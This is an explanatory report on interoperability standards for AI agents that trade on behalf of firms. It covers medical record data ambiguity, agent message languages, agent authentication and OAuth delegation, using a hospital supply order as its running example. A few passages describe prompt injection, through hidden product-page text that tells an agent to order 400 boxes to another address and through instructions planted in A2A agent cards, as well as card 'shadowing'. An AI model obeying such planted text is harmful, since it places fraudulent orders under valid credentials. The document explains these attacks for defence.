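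### Later checks

D'Amore led a larger study, with colleagues from government and industry, of more than 50 certified products that used a newer version of the format. The team saw progress on many of the earlier problems, according to D'Amore's article *Measuring the Promises of Interoperability* (Chief Healthcare Executive, 2019). The validator that came with the standard still missed some critical errors. Thirty-eight systems displayed the same three medications in very different ways. For the painkiller Tylenol, one showed "For ten days as needed" and another showed "As needed, quantity 10". A patient who follows the first direction might take far more than ten tablets.

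*Semantic Interoperability* (D'Amore, 2018), a set of slides, gives an example similar to the hospital's order. A patient's weight was 194 pounds in the text but 194 kilograms in the coded data. Since 194 pounds is 88 kilograms, a program that used the coded weight to calculate a drug dose would give 2.2 times the correct dose. D'Amore worked for and partly owned Diameter Health, a company that cleans up medical data, so he had a commercial reason to stress such problems. But the slides also report that errors fell between 2014 and 2018.

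Systems from the same vendor interpret each other's data much better than systems from different vendors do. One study, which the blog e-CareManagement summarizes, gave pairs of sites an average score of 0.68 when they used the same vendor's product and 0.22 when they didn't. All the sites had access to the same national standards, so the most likely explanation is that copies of the same product share definitions that no standard contains.

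In a national survey, *EHR Interoperability Experiences Reported by Family Physicians*, fewer than a third of family physicians often received outside information automatically in their record system, and many of those who did found it hard to locate or use.

### Remedies and their gaps

Standards users have four main ways to reduce ambiguity, and each one misses some errors.

A profile narrows a standard by removing options. DLA's *850 Purchase Order*, the profile that the US Defense Logistics Agency gives its suppliers, marks many X12 fields "Not Used" and discourages free text where a coded field is available. It also assigns a meaning to ZZZ, X12's code for "Mutually defined", using it for guaranteed minimum and maximum purchases. Boeing's profile leaves BX off its list of units, so a supplier can't receive a Boeing order counted in boxes. These choices work well within one profile, but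 a supplier to both buyers has to follow two sets of rules, and ZZZ may mean something else to a third customer. Insurers' companion guides are also profiles, and they show what happens when every large partner writes its own.

Required vocabularies stop firms from inventing codes. D'Amore and colleagues recommended that certification tests check every code against the official lists. This check would have caught one product's use of a withdrawn LOINC code for body mass index, but not a valid code for the wrong thing, such as CA on the hospital's order. A program could compare the code with the name next to it and detect that "penicillin" and "codeine" differ, but only if the sender included both the code and the name.

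HL7 uses public test events, such as the connectathons that helped shape FHIR, to find problems that a committee can't foresee. Some of the guidance in HL7's *Consolidated CDA (C-CDA)* comes from cross-vendor events and reviews of documents that organizations had exchanged since 2012. HL7 can then approve corrections to the standard. ONC notes that these "patches" include fixes for ambiguous requirements, which even a careful vendor could have misread. Test events can still miss problems because the engineers can ask each other what a field means, usually bring sample patient data, and don't test with software that a hospital has customized over ten years.

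Certification gives vendors a strong reason to fix whatever the test covers. ONC reports that nearly 40% of hospitals adopted systems certified to its 2015 requirements between 2016 and 2018, and that this raised their engagement in exchanging data by 18%. ONC runs the program, so it has an interest in the result. The figure also measures whether hospitals exchanged data, and the 2014 study shows that hospitals can exchange data the receiver can't use. *Success and Challenges Querying OMOP-transformed EHR Data from Different Healthcare Organizations* similarly describes capturing the data elements that certification now requires as only a first step, because other organizations still have to retrieve and read them.

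Testing real documents would close part of this gap. ONC reported in *The C-CDA Scorecard Continues to Improve C-CDA Implementation across Health IT Settings* (2020) that its scorecard had assessed more than 100,000 documents in a year. Organizations were exchanging hundreds of millions a year at the time, so the scorecard assessed well under one in a thousand.

A network can go further by making tests a condition of membership. The Sequoia Project began testing the content of exchanged documents in February 2018, according to *How Carequality, The Sequoia Project, and eHealth Exchange Support the Interoperable Exchange*. The paper lists optional fields, inconsistent vocabulary and ambiguous specifications among the industry's common problems. eHealth Exchange, a national health data network, expects members that can't fix every error to submit a repair plan or request a waiver within 16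 months. A certified vendor outside such a network has no deadline, but 16 months is still a long time to leave an error such as a weight in the wrong unit.

*Deconstructing the Interoperability Stack*, a 2026 review, credits part of the document format's success to its readable text, which let clinicians understand records that their software could not fully process. An agent can read that text too. In 2014 the researchers needed human reviewers to find a dose in the coded data that contradicted the text, but a language model could compare the two in every incoming document.

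### Agent languages based on belief

Researchers tried to settle what messages between software agents mean long before language models existed. KQML came out of a US defense research program in the early 1990s, and an international consortium first published FIPA-ACL in 1997. Both languages classify each message by what the sender is doing, such as asking, informing or requesting. A message can also name the vocabulary its content uses, which both languages call an ontology. The hospital's agent could name a medical supplies vocabulary that defines a box, and a distributor's agent that didn't know the vocabulary could reply that it didn't. An A2A message has no required field for naming a vocabulary.

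Both languages define the types of message by what agents believe and intend. In FIPA-ACL, agent *i* may inform agent *j* that *p* is true only if two conditions hold:

- *i* believes *p*
- *i* does not believe that *j* already has a view about *p*

The intended effect is that *j* comes to believe *p*. So if the distributor's agent informs the hospital's agent that it has 40 boxes in stock, it follows the standard only if it believes this.

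Munindar Singh, a computer scientist, objected in 1998 that outsiders can't check what an agent believes. The hospital can inspect the message from the distributor's agent, but it can't tell a lie from an honest mistake or a software fault. A standard that no one can test also can't support certification. Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. The distributor's agent would then commit its firm to having 40 boxes, whatever the agent believed, and the hospital could compare that commitment with the delivery.

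This objection applies even more strongly to A2A, whose agents deliberately hide their internal workings from each other. A2A's designers avoided the problem by defining what outsiders can see, so a client can check whether a task has ended as "completed" without knowing what the other agent believes. But A2A has no standard message that commits the distributor to deliver 40 boxes. A commitment is also useful only if someone can enforce it, which raises questions of liability.

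### What tests of A2A and MCP check

Both protocols have public conformance test suites. A2A's suite calls a running agent and compares its responses with the specification. Some tests apply to every agent, and others only to the functions that an agent's card declares. MCP's suite runs similar exchanges with clients and servers, for example to check that a server lists its tools in the required structure. These tests resemble the validator that the certified record systems had to pass. They can detect that an agent reported an undefined task state, but not that it shipped cases to a customer who wanted boxes.

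A2A's skill descriptions are harder to test than codes because they are ordinary text. An agent that advertises "ordering of medical disposables" could reject infusion sets without contradicting its description. The sample requests on an agent's card could serve as tests, but the specification doesn't require the agent's owner to publish the correct results.

A trade body could write tests for its own field that check whether agents interpret messages correctly. In one test, an agent might receive an order for 40 boxes of a fictional product that comes in cases of ten, and pass only if it confirms 40 boxes at $3,600. In another, the order might leave out the unit, and the agent would pass only if it paused the task and asked which unit was meant. Both tests would work with A2A in its current form, because it already has an "input required" task state.

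An agent that uses a language model also needs many more tests than a fixed program, because it may interpret the same order differently on another day. Suppose an agent misreads one order in 100. It would pass all of 20 tests about 82% of the time (0.99^20). A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one error would need 299 tests, or 598 if the agent misreads one order in 200. The tester would have to repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model.

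Sellers of agents could do what the vendors did in 2014. If they know the fictional product and its ten boxes, they can prepare their agents for that case, and buyers will again learn only how well the agents handle the test.

### Settling meaning in conversation

Some people in health data standards want agents to settle meaning themselves. In 2025, Mark Kramer and May Terry proposed what they call language-first interoperability. According to the summary of their argument in Better's *How conversational interoperability completes EHDS*, two organizations that want to share data today must first agree on its structure and write detailed guides, which can take months or years. Under the proposal, the organizations' agents would work out in ordinary language what each side needs, then send the data in a standard format such as FHIR.

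For a referral, a clinic's agent would ask to send a patient to a hospital's heart specialists. The hospital's agent would reply with its admission criteria, and the clinic's agent would supply the matching records. TechMagic's *Language-First Interoperability in Healthcare* says that MITRE, a nonprofit research organization where Terry works, plans pilots and a connectathon. It also describes a startup's basic version of this approach, which checks whether patients qualify for clinical trials, but gives no error rates for any of these projects.

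Supporters expect the method to save time and help small clinics that can't afford integration staff. They also note that the agents' conversation leaves a record of why each side sent what it did. Critics reply that ordinary language is ambiguous. Axel Vanraes, a health technology founder whom TechMagic interviewed, accepts that agents could speed up agreement but argues that organizations would still need a foundation of shared meanings.

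Terry answers the critics that standards are less precise than they look. Many medical terms have no formal definition, and an engineer's undocumented workaround can become an accepted fact that nobody examines. The studies of certified systems support this. The clerk who put CA next to "box" left nothing for anyone to discuss, whereas in a conversation the parties at least put the question into words.

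If the hospital's agent had asked, "How many boxes are in your case?", the answer would have prevented the mistake, but neither agent had any reason to ask. A compulsory unit field makes the sender specify the unit even when neither agent would have raised the question.

Conversation between agents also produces private agreements. If the agents of 50 firms worked pair by pair, they could reach 1,225 separate understandings, each like a small companion guide. The agents might write them with almost no effort, but no one else could test them, and a correction in one would not reach the rest. This would be less of a problem if agents used conversation to find recurring differences and people then wrote the common answers into a shared profile. Vanraes and Terry both see some role like this for AI.

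### Does AI make detailed standards less valuable?

Mandel, whose scorecard exposed the weak codes in 2014, is now Microsoft's chief architect for health and works on language-first interoperability. In the podcast episode *Emerging Technologies Part 3*, Mandel argues that AI will greatly reduce the value of detailed standards for data structure, because it can increasingly interpret unstructured data. Attention would then move from formatting to who may access what, and under which conditions.

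Ewout Kramer, one of FHIR's original architects, and his colleague Ward Weistra take the opposite view. In *The AI Paradox*, evestel published their interview under an episode title saying that language models in health care need more structured data. According to ONC, the US government also still treats HL7's standards as the core "language" of exchange for AI systems.

The two positions conflict less if we consider structure and meaning separately. A language model can find a quantity in a letter, a spreadsheet or an X12 line, so it matters less than before whether everyone puts it in the same position, which supports Mandel. But even a model that reads better cannot supply a unit that the sender left out. Standards writers could therefore spend less effort on message layout and more on deciding which facts every message must contain.

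HL7 is trying to make its standards easier for models to use. Vreeman (2026), in *Embracing AI as a Force Multiplier for Health Data Standards*, explains that the usual web pages and code are too wordy for many models, so HL7 has begun publishing trial versions in plainer text. It also lets anyone use FHIR's text without restriction, and relies on its trademark to stop people from selling something else under the FHIR name. A model that has learned FHIR well should write more valid records, but whether they are also correct depends on the information it has about the patient.

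*A Model-Driven Engineering Approach to AI-Powered Healthcare Platforms* (Raheem, Elgammal and colleagues, 2025) proposes defining what data means in advance instead of working it out in conversation. The paper's graphical language ties every data element to a concept in a shared vocabulary before anyone analyzes it, and software then generates the code. This makes the meaning explicit and traceable, but each hospital first has to align its data with the vocabulary, and that is the step where laboratories choose the wrong LOINC code.

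### Visible failures and plausible guesses

Accuracy rates for language models that convert records can mislead because they count only correct answers. Suppose a distributor receives 1,000 order lines, of which 20 have no unit. A conventional interface processes 980 correctly and rejects the 20. A language model processes all 1,000 and guesses the 20 missing units, getting 16 right and 4 wrong. The model scores higher on the usual measure, with 99.6% of lines correct against 98%.

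Including costs can change the ranking. If each rejected line takes $15 of staff time to sort out, the conventional interface costs $300. If each wrong delivery costs $400 to reverse, the model's four errors cost $1,600. The model would be cheaper only if a wrong delivery cost less than $75. The distributor also knows which 20 lines the interface rejected, but learns which four the model got wrong only when customers complain.

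If, on the same figures, a question costs $15 and a mistake $400, an agent should guess only when its chance of being wrong is below 15/400, or 3.75%. It should reformat a telephone number without asking, but ask about a missing unit. The rule works only if the agent estimates its own uncertainty well, because a model that is confidently wrong will not ask. A test of translation should therefore report separately how often a model is right, how often it asks and how often it is wrong without asking. It should also include records with missing facts, where asking is the only correct response.

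D'Amore and colleagues recommended the old internet principle of being strict about what one sends and tolerant of what one accepts, but noted that no software can reliably fill in missing data or resolve contradictions. Language models make tolerance so easy that senders may lose their reason to be strict. When an interface rejects the hospital's order because the unit is missing, someone at the hospital learns of the problem and can fix the software. If an agent supplies the unit instead, the order goes through and the hospital keeps sending incomplete orders, including to distributors whose agents guess a different unit.

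Agents can at least label their guesses. HL7's *AI Talks* describes new codes for marking data that an AI asserted and for recording that an AI converted a record from one format to another. A doctor or another program can then treat the data with more caution. A distributor's agent could similarly return the order with "unit: case (assumed)" so that the hospital can object before the 40 cases ship.

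## Authentication: which firm and which agent is calling

An agent that wants to question a suspicious order has to know whom to ask. Authentication establishes who or what is sending a message, and authorization establishes what that sender is allowed to do. A distributor needs both before it ships anything, because a nurse's login may be genuine even though the hospital has never authorized nurses to buy infusion sets.

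### Four identities in one order

When the hospital's purchasing agent sends an order, the question of who is calling has at least four correct answers.

| Identity | In the hospital's order | Typical proof | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal organization | The hospital, which will owe the money | A certificate from an issuer that checked the company register | Whether anyone at the hospital wanted this order |
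| Human principal | The buyer who asked for infusion sets | A login with a password and a phone code | Whether the agent did what the buyer asked |
| Software agent | The purchasing agent | A signature made with the agent's private key | Which customer the agent is working for |
| Running copy | The copy that started this morning, with its model version and instructions | A short-lived key for that one process | Whether someone has manipulated the text it reads |

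Knowing one of these identities often isn't enough to determine the others. A supplier may run the same purchasing agent for 300 hospitals, so a key that identifies the agent doesn't identify the hospital. An agent may also keep ordering under a buyer's login after the buyer has left the hospital.

The running copy of an agent is the hardest to identify. If the supplier switches the agent to a new model overnight, its name and key can stay the same, and a distributor that tested the old version can't tell that its test results are out of date. An A2A card has a version field, but the agent's owner fills it in. Stronger proof would need a signed statement from the company that runs the model, or hardware that measures the loaded software and signs the result.

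### Certificates between EDI partners

An X12 message starts with the sender's identifier, which anyone can type. On the old value-added networks this mattered little, because the network knew which customer's mailbox a message came from. Firms that sent messages directly to each other with AS2 needed another way to verify the sender.

Each firm generates two linked keys. It keeps the private key and puts the public key in a certificate, a file that ties the key to the firm's name. The hospital and the distributor swap certificates, and each loads the other's into its software. To send an order, the hospital's software computes a hash, a short value that changes if any character of the order changes, and signs it with its private key. The distributor's software checks the signature against the stored certificate and returns a signed receipt containing the hash of what it received.

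The security of this arrangement depends on how the firms exchanged certificates. Many firms issue their own, so no third party has checked the name on them. If a fraudster emails the distributor a "replacement" certificate for the hospital and a clerk loads it, the software will accept the fraudster's orders as the hospital's. Careful firms phone a known contact before loading a new certificate. Certificates also expire, so a distributor with 200 customers whose certificates last two years has to handle about 100 replacements a year. If the hospital's private key leaks, the hospital has to warn every partner itself.

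An AS2 signature identifies the hospital's EDI system, not the buyer or the program that created the order. Firms could accept this because the system sent only what its programmers had specified.

### Provider numbers

HIPAA also called for standard identifiers. Since 2007, American doctors, hospitals and other providers that bill electronically have used the National Provider Identifier, a ten-digit number that the federal agency running Medicare issues for free. Individuals and organizations get separate numbers, so a claim can identify both the surgeon and the hospital. A doctor keeps the same number after moving to another state. The last digit is a checksum of the others, so software can catch most typing mistakes.

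The number identifies a provider but doesn't prove who is using it. Anyone can look it up in a public directory, so a fraudster can copy a real surgeon's number onto a false claim. The agency also issues the number without checking whether the provider has a license. If an agent's order included the hospital's provider number, the distributor would know which hospital to check, but would still have to verify that the order came from that hospital.

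### Registering apps with hospital systems

Researchers at Boston Children's Hospital and Harvard developed SMART on FHIR in the 2010s to connect outside apps to medical record systems. A developer first registers the app with the record system, giving its name, the kinds of data it will request and the web addresses where the system may send users back. The developer then gets a client identifier. An app that can store secrets safely also gets a password or registers a public key.

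When a doctor opens the app, four things happen:

1. The app sends the doctor's browser to the hospital's login server, along with the client identifier.
2. The doctor signs in there, so the app never sees the doctor's password.
3. The server sends a one-time code to the address that the developer registered. An impostor who copied the client identifier wouldn't receive the code.
4. The app exchanges the code for a token, a string that works for a limited time and only for the approved kinds of data.

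The hospital's server therefore identifies the app and the doctor separately and links the two in a token. This is the older method that comes closest to giving a distributor the information it would want about a purchasing agent and its buyer.

SMART also has a mode for programs that run unattended, such as a nightly export. The program signs its request with its registered key, and no person signs in. A purchasing agent that reorders stock at 3 a.m. would also have no person signing in. Registration has to happen in many places, because a hospital usually has to switch on an app for its own system even after the vendor has accepted it. In return, the hospital can delete an app's registration, and the app loses access once its last token expires.

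### What a missing identifier costs: US patients

HIPAA called for a patient number too, but many people objected that it would threaten privacy. In 1998 Congress barred the health department from spending money to adopt one, and renewed the ban for decades. American hospitals therefore match patients by comparing names, birth dates, addresses, sex and phone numbers.

Those details can fail to identify a patient even when no one makes a mistake. The hospital system of Harris County, Texas, found 2,488 patients named Maria Garcia among about 3.5 million records, and 231 of them shared a birth date with another Maria Garcia. That is the number expected by chance if their births were spread evenly over 70 years.

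Moves, marriages and typing errors make patient records harder to match. According to a 2014 report for ONC, Kaiser Permanente matched patients more than 90% of the time within one of its regions, but only about 50% to 60% between regions that used the same vendor's software. Intermountain Healthcare in Utah raised its match rate with one outside partner from about 10% to more than 95% after years of work on its data and matching rules. Shaun Grannis and colleagues (2019) tested a simpler remedy, standardizing addresses and last names. In one test, this raised the share of true matches found from about 81% to about 92%.

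A hospital that accepts weaker evidence will miss fewer matches but merge more records of different people. A missed match may hide an allergy, while a false match can add a stranger's allergy to a patient's chart or wrongly show that the patient has none. If hospitals shared one number for each patient, they would confuse patients with the same name, such as Maria Garcia, much less often, though clerks would sometimes enter the wrong number.

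Firms that trade through agents could have the same problem. Many American hospitals are called St. Mary's, and an agent that has only a name and a city may pick the wrong one without asking.

### Genuine credentials, fraudulent payments: Bangladesh Bank

In February 2016, thieves who had broken into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank used its operators' credentials on SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. They sent 35 instructions to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where the central bank kept dollars, to move about $951 million.

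The New York Fed carried out five of them, worth $101 million. A $20 million transfer to Sri Lanka came back after a bank noticed "foundation" misspelled as "fandation" in the recipient's name. The other $81 million went to accounts in the Philippines, and much of it then disappeared through casinos. The central bank's staff noticed the theft late because the thieves had struck just before a weekend and their software deleted records of the messages and interfered with the printer that produced confirmations.

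SWIFT said that the thieves had not breached its network. The New York Fed had received properly authenticated messages from Bangladesh Bank's terminal. As designed, the authentication check confirmed that the sender held the bank's credentials, but it couldn't establish whether anyone at the bank wanted the payments.

The Fed stopped the other 30 instructions because of what they contained. Some happened to name a bank branch on Jupiter Street in Manila, and "Jupiter" also appeared on a sanctions list, which prompted a review. There were other warning signs from the start, including an unusual number of large payments and private individuals among the recipients.

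SWIFT responded with a security program that requires members to protect their computers and to report every year on how well they meet its controls. Members can ask to see each other's reports. This was sensible because a bank that trusts another bank's credential depends on that bank's computer security.

An attacker may not need to steal a credential to misuse an agent. A product page could contain hidden text instructing any agent that reads it to order 400 boxes for delivery to another address. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. If the hospital's agent followed the instruction, the order would carry a valid signature from that agent, so a stronger signature would not prevent the attack.

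### Checking a signed agent card

A2A's signed cards let a caller check the agent it is about to call. Suppose the distributor's website is medsupply.example. The hospital's agent would check the distributor's card as follows:

1. It fetches the card from the fixed path on medsupply.example. The encryption that websites normally use already shows that the server controls that domain.
2. It reads the card's signature block, which names the signing method and the key, and can include a web address for fetching the public key.
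3. It removes the signature block and any fields that hold only default values, then sorts the remaining fields and strips out extra spaces. The signer did the same, so both sides work from identical text. If their software disagrees about which default fields to drop, a genuine card fails.
4. It checks the signature with the public key. Changing a single character of the card makes this step fail.
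5. It checks that the key belongs to the distributor, for example because the key's address is also on medsupply.example and the hospital has that domain in its supplier file.

The fifth step connects the card to a firm, and A2A leaves it to the caller. An impostor who owns medsuply.example, with one "p", can publish a card, sign it and point to their own key, and the card will pass the first four steps. As Ghumare explains in the guide to version 1.0, a signature protects the card's integrity, but the caller has to decide separately whether to trust the organization behind the key. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* lists what that decision involves, including which issuers to accept, how to obtain their keys and what to do when someone withdraws a key.

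A signature adds little when the card comes directly from the distributor's website, since an intruder who can replace the card there may also be able to replace the key. It is more useful when the card comes from a registry or another agent. Ghumare describes an attack called shadowing, in which someone copies a trusted card and changes only the network address. The hospital's agent would detect this if it accepted only cards signed with the distributor's key.

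Ghumare also describes cards that carry prompt injections. The calling agent's model reads a card's descriptions and sample requests, so an instruction hidden there reaches the model. A signature helps the hospital identify who published the text, but the agent should still treat the text as untrusted.

### Web Bot Auth: signed requests

Web Bot Auth works in the other direction and lets a website check which agent is calling it. Websites have recognized automated visitors by the name their software sends, which anyone can fake, or by network address, which can be misleading when many companies rent the same cloud servers. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) specifies the replacement. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, and Major works at Google.

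The agent's operator publishes its public keys at a fixed path on its own domain. The agent adds three headers, or lines of information, to its web request. One contains the signature, one lists what the signature covers and when it expires, and one gives the web address of the keys. The first time an agent visits the distributor's website, the site fetches the keys from that address and checks the signature. It can use its stored copy of the keys to check later signatures.

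A valid signature proves that someone who holds a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorized the request. An operator can still abandon one address and start again under another. The method is for honest operators who want websites to recognize them.

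The specification requires the signature to cover at least the website's address. If it covers nothing more, anyone who obtains one signed request can attach its signature to a different request to that site until the signature expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. A signature can also cover the page and the type of request. To cover the contents, the agent has to add a hash of them, which the specification leaves optional because most automated visitors only read pages. A hospital's agent should always add the hash, because otherwise the signature won't protect the "40" or the "boxes" in an order.

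A website can also misidentify a caller if it stores keys under the key's identifier alone. An attacker can then sign with its own key, which the site has already stored, and claim the hospital's address to pass as the hospital. The hospital could not detect this, because the site would never fetch the hospital's keys. The specification therefore requires sites to look up the address and key as a pair.

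An operator can replace its keys without losing its reputation, because websites recognize its address, not its key. But the specification defines no way to revoke a stolen key. After the operator deletes the key, each website keeps accepting it until the website's stored copy expires. In the specification's sample, a copy lasts a day, so an agent using the stolen key to send an order every minute could place 1,440 orders.

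### Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

Online shops have a practical reason to want agents to identify themselves, because the shops' fraud checks look for customers who don't behave like people. The law firm FBT Gibbons gives the example of 3-D Secure, the card industry's method for checking online shoppers, in which the card's issuing bank may receive up to 150 pieces of data about the shopper's device and behavior. An agent running in a data center shows no typing rhythm or screen touches, so the bank asks for a code sent by text message. The agent can't receive the code, and the purchase fails.

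Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. The protocol uses Web Bot Auth's signed requests. Web Bot Auth has no organization that decides which agents to approve, and Visa's protocol adds one. According to VentureBeat, Visa vets each agent, gives approved ones a signing key and keeps the registry that shops check. FBT Gibbons says the agent presents a signature showing that Visa approved it, an element linking it to a shopper's existing profile, and another signature covering the payment details.

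Shops can leave the checking to a company such as Cloudflare. *Securing agentic commerce* (Lohe and Allen) lists seven checks that Cloudflare's software makes. The software confirms that the signature headers are present, finds the agent's key, and checks that the signature hasn't expired. It then checks that no one has used the request's nonce, a one-time value, before, and that a tag shows whether the agent is there to browse or to pay. Last, it reconstructs the signed text and verifies the signature.

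Visa's rules are stricter than Web Bot Auth's in ways that suit purchases. According to the project's software page, *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), each signature is valid for one use on one page of one shop's website. Web Bot Auth makes both limits optional. But Visa's protocol uses its own tags, and Meunier and Major allow websites to discard signatures that don't carry Web Bot Auth's tag. A site that follows Web Bot Auth strictly might therefore ignore a Visa agent's signature.

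The protocol's main advance is linking the agent to the shopper it acts for. Forestell (2025), Visa's chief product and strategy officer, says in *From bot to buyer* that merchants dealing with an agent will know "exactly who it is working for". That goes too far for a firm's purchases. A shop may learn that an agent acts for a certain cardholder, but a distributor also needs to know whether that cardholder may buy for the hospital.

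Visa's control over approval worries some observers. VentureBeat reports that at the launch Visa would not disclose its detailed criteria, how many agents it had approved or how long vetting took. By April 2026, according to FBT Gibbons, Visa's binding rules required identity verification for purchases by agents, while Mastercard's public rulebook did not yet mention agents. PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026) reported that Visa released a new version of its agent wallet, called Visa CLI, in November.

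### Who issues and withdraws each credential

The methods differ most in what happens after something goes wrong.

| Credential | Who issues it | Who can withdraw it | When withdrawal takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AS2 certificate | Often the firm itself | Each partner, by deleting its copy | When each partner acts |
| SMART on FHIR registration | The record system or hospital | The record system or hospital | When the app's last token expires |
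| Key for an A2A card | The agent's owner | The agent's owner | When each caller checks again |
| Web Bot Auth key | The agent's operator | The agent's operator | When each website refreshes its copy |
| Trusted Agent Protocol key | Visa, after vetting | Visa, which keeps the registry | When each shop or its provider refreshes its copy |

With A2A cards and Web Bot Auth, only the agent's owner can withdraw a key. This works if someone steals the key, but not if the owner is the fraudster. Neither method has a body like OpenPeppol that can expel a fraudulent owner, so each website has to block that owner separately.

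### How settled agent authentication is

In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity center published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), and asked for comments by 2 April. Much of the paper consists of basic questions, including what counts as strong authentication for an agent, who should issue, update and revoke its keys, and how to tie an agent to a person who approves its actions. Another is whether an agent's identity should last for only one task or stay fixed, which determines whether it identifies a running copy or the agent itself.

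The paper lists existing standards that might supply answers. One is OAuth, the standard for access tokens that MCP already uses and SMART on FHIR builds on. Another is SPIFFE, which gives each running program a cryptographic identity, so it could help with the fourth identity. NIST expects to demonstrate in a laboratory how such standards work together and to publish a practical guide.

Organizations sent more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference session on 10 November. Galluzzo, one of the paper's four authors, says the responses shaped the project that NIST now plans. The number shows how many organizations want guidance, but not whether they agree.

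The project will also leave out the hospital's problem at first, because Booth and colleagues limit it to agents inside an enterprise, which can control both the agents and the systems they use. The project may cover agents from untrusted outside sources later. If the guide succeeds, the hospital will know how to identify its own purchasing agent, but the distributor will still need another way to identify that agent.

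Download counts point in a similar direction. In the comparison published in December 2026, Edwards found that Web Bot Auth had the most downloads of the identity methods. But Web Bot Auth identifies only the agent, so a website still can't tell whom the agent acts for or what that person allowed. Edwards, whose own business is digital identity, concludes that identity and delegation are the least settled parts of the agent protocols, with many competing approaches and no clear winner.

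Request signing may lead partly because it requires so little. An operator publishes a key and signs its agent's requests, and a website can check the signatures without having a contract with the operator. By contrast, proving whom the agent acts for requires agreement on how to identify firms and people and whose claims to accept.

### One registry or several

A shared registry would give every distributor one place to check agents and report fraud. It would also give whoever ran it power over every firm that trades through agents. VentureBeat raises this concern about Visa, whose approval process could favor large technology companies over startups. An error in the registry, such as deleting the hospital's entry, could also affect every distributor at once.

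Having several registries spreads the power but can weaken security. Suppose each of five registries has an independent 2% chance of admitting an impostor in a given year. If distributors accept agents from any of the five, the chance that at least one impostor gets in is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6%. The web has had this problem because browsers accept certificates from many issuers. In 2011, intruders at one issuer, the Dutch company DigiNotar, created false certificates for Google and hundreds of other names. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, which went bankrupt, and Dutch government websites that relied on it had to replace their certificates in a hurry.

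Agents will probably be listed in several registries in any case. Lohe and Allen report that Visa and Mastercard each started with its own directory. Agent Community's *The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack* (2026) found in April that no single method of finding agents had won, though Agent Community is bidding to run a .agent internet domain and would like to supply such a method itself. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for one protocol to win. Some companies are trying to reduce the problems this causes. McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) reports that the three companies were working on this in September 2026.

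During the 2008 crisis, financial regulators struggled to work out which firms owed money to which. They later created the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code for organizations. Several dozen accredited organizations issue the codes, but all use one format and add their records to one public database, and a firm can change issuers without changing its code. A newer, digitally signed version can also show that a named person acts for the organization.

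Agent registries could copy this arrangement if they agreed on the identifier and competed on vetting. Web Bot Auth offers a start because its identifier is a web address that the operator owns. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a common card on which an operator describes its agent's identity, purpose and expected request rate. A hospital trade body and a payment card network could then each vet a hospital's agent and list it at the same address. If one of them dropped the hospital, the hospital would keep its address and its place on the other list.

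The distributor would still have to choose which lists to trust. For a $3,600 order from a regular customer, a signature from a familiar address may be enough. A $36,000 order from an unknown hospital justifies a phone call to a number the distributor found somewhere other than the agent's card.

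## Delegation: proving what an agent was allowed to do

A phone call can establish whether the hospital exists and whether the purchasing agent belongs to it, but the distributor would still need to know whether the hospital allowed that agent to spend $36,000 on infusion sets. Delegation means passing some of one's authority to an agent, which may pass part of it on. A firm that receives an order from an agent can ask five questions to check the delegation behind it.

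| Question | The hospital's answer |
|---|---|
| Who granted the authority? | The head of purchasing |
| To whom? | The purchasing agent |
| For what? | Medical supplies, up to $40,000 a month |
| Until when? | 31 December |
| May the agent pass it on? | No |

The order for 40 cases passes every check, even though the delivery was ten times too large. The hospital lets its head of purchasing make such grants, the agent placed the order itself before the end of December, and infusion sets are medical supplies. The $36,000 invoice also fits under the limit if the hospital has bought little else that month.

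The limit didn't help because it applied to a month's spending, not to each order. A limit of $5,000 per order would have stopped the invoice with little extra work for buyers. If the agent places 20 orders a month and two properly exceed $5,000, a buyer has to approve only those two. But a money limit catches this kind of mistake only when the goods are expensive. For a product that costs $9 a box, the same confusion turns a $360 order into a $3,600 one, still under $5,000. A limit on quantity, such as twice the usual order, would catch both mistakes, but someone has to set it for each product and state the unit.

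### Permissions in OAuth

OAuth, the standard behind SMART on FHIR's tokens, limits a program's access with scopes, which are labels for permitted actions. A distributor might define `orders.read` for viewing past orders and `orders.create` for placing new ones.

Scopes can describe kinds of action but are poorly suited to describing amounts. An agent with `orders.create` can order one box or a thousand cases unless the distributor's software sets a limit. A 2023 addition to OAuth lets a program request more exact permissions, such as permission to pay a specific amount to a specific company, but each industry has to define the fields for its own transactions.

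An OAuth token can link a person to one program, which is enough when that program calls one service. If the program hands part of the work to a second program, OAuth's original design has no field to identify the second one. Developers often get around this by giving the second program the first one's token, but the service then logs the first program as the caller.

### A token for both the buyer and the agent

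In 2020 the IETF published an addition to OAuth called token exchange, which fills this gap. Suppose a buyer at the hospital has asked the purchasing agent for infusion sets, and the agent is ready to order:

1. The agent sends the hospital's login server two tokens, one representing the buyer and one representing the agent.
2. It asks for a new token that works only at the distributor's ordering service and only for creating orders.
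3. The server checks both tokens, and checks the hospital's rules on whether this agent may act for this buyer.
4. The server returns a new token, which might expire after ten minutes.

The new token would look roughly like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.hospital.example",
  "sub": "buyer-417",
  "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent" },
  "aud": "https://orders.medsupply.example",
  "scope": "orders.create",
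  "exp": 1796500000
}
```

The issuer (`iss`) is the hospital's server, the subject (`sub`) is the buyer, and the actor (`act`) is the agent, so the distributor can see all three separately. The audience (`aud`) is the only service that should accept the token, and `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since 1970. An optional field, `may_act`, lists who else may act for the buyer.

Token exchange also allows what the standard calls impersonation, in which the new token identifies the buyer but not the agent. This suits older software that expects a single user, but the distributor can no longer tell that an agent placed the order.

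### Narrowing authority from hospital to distributor to carrier

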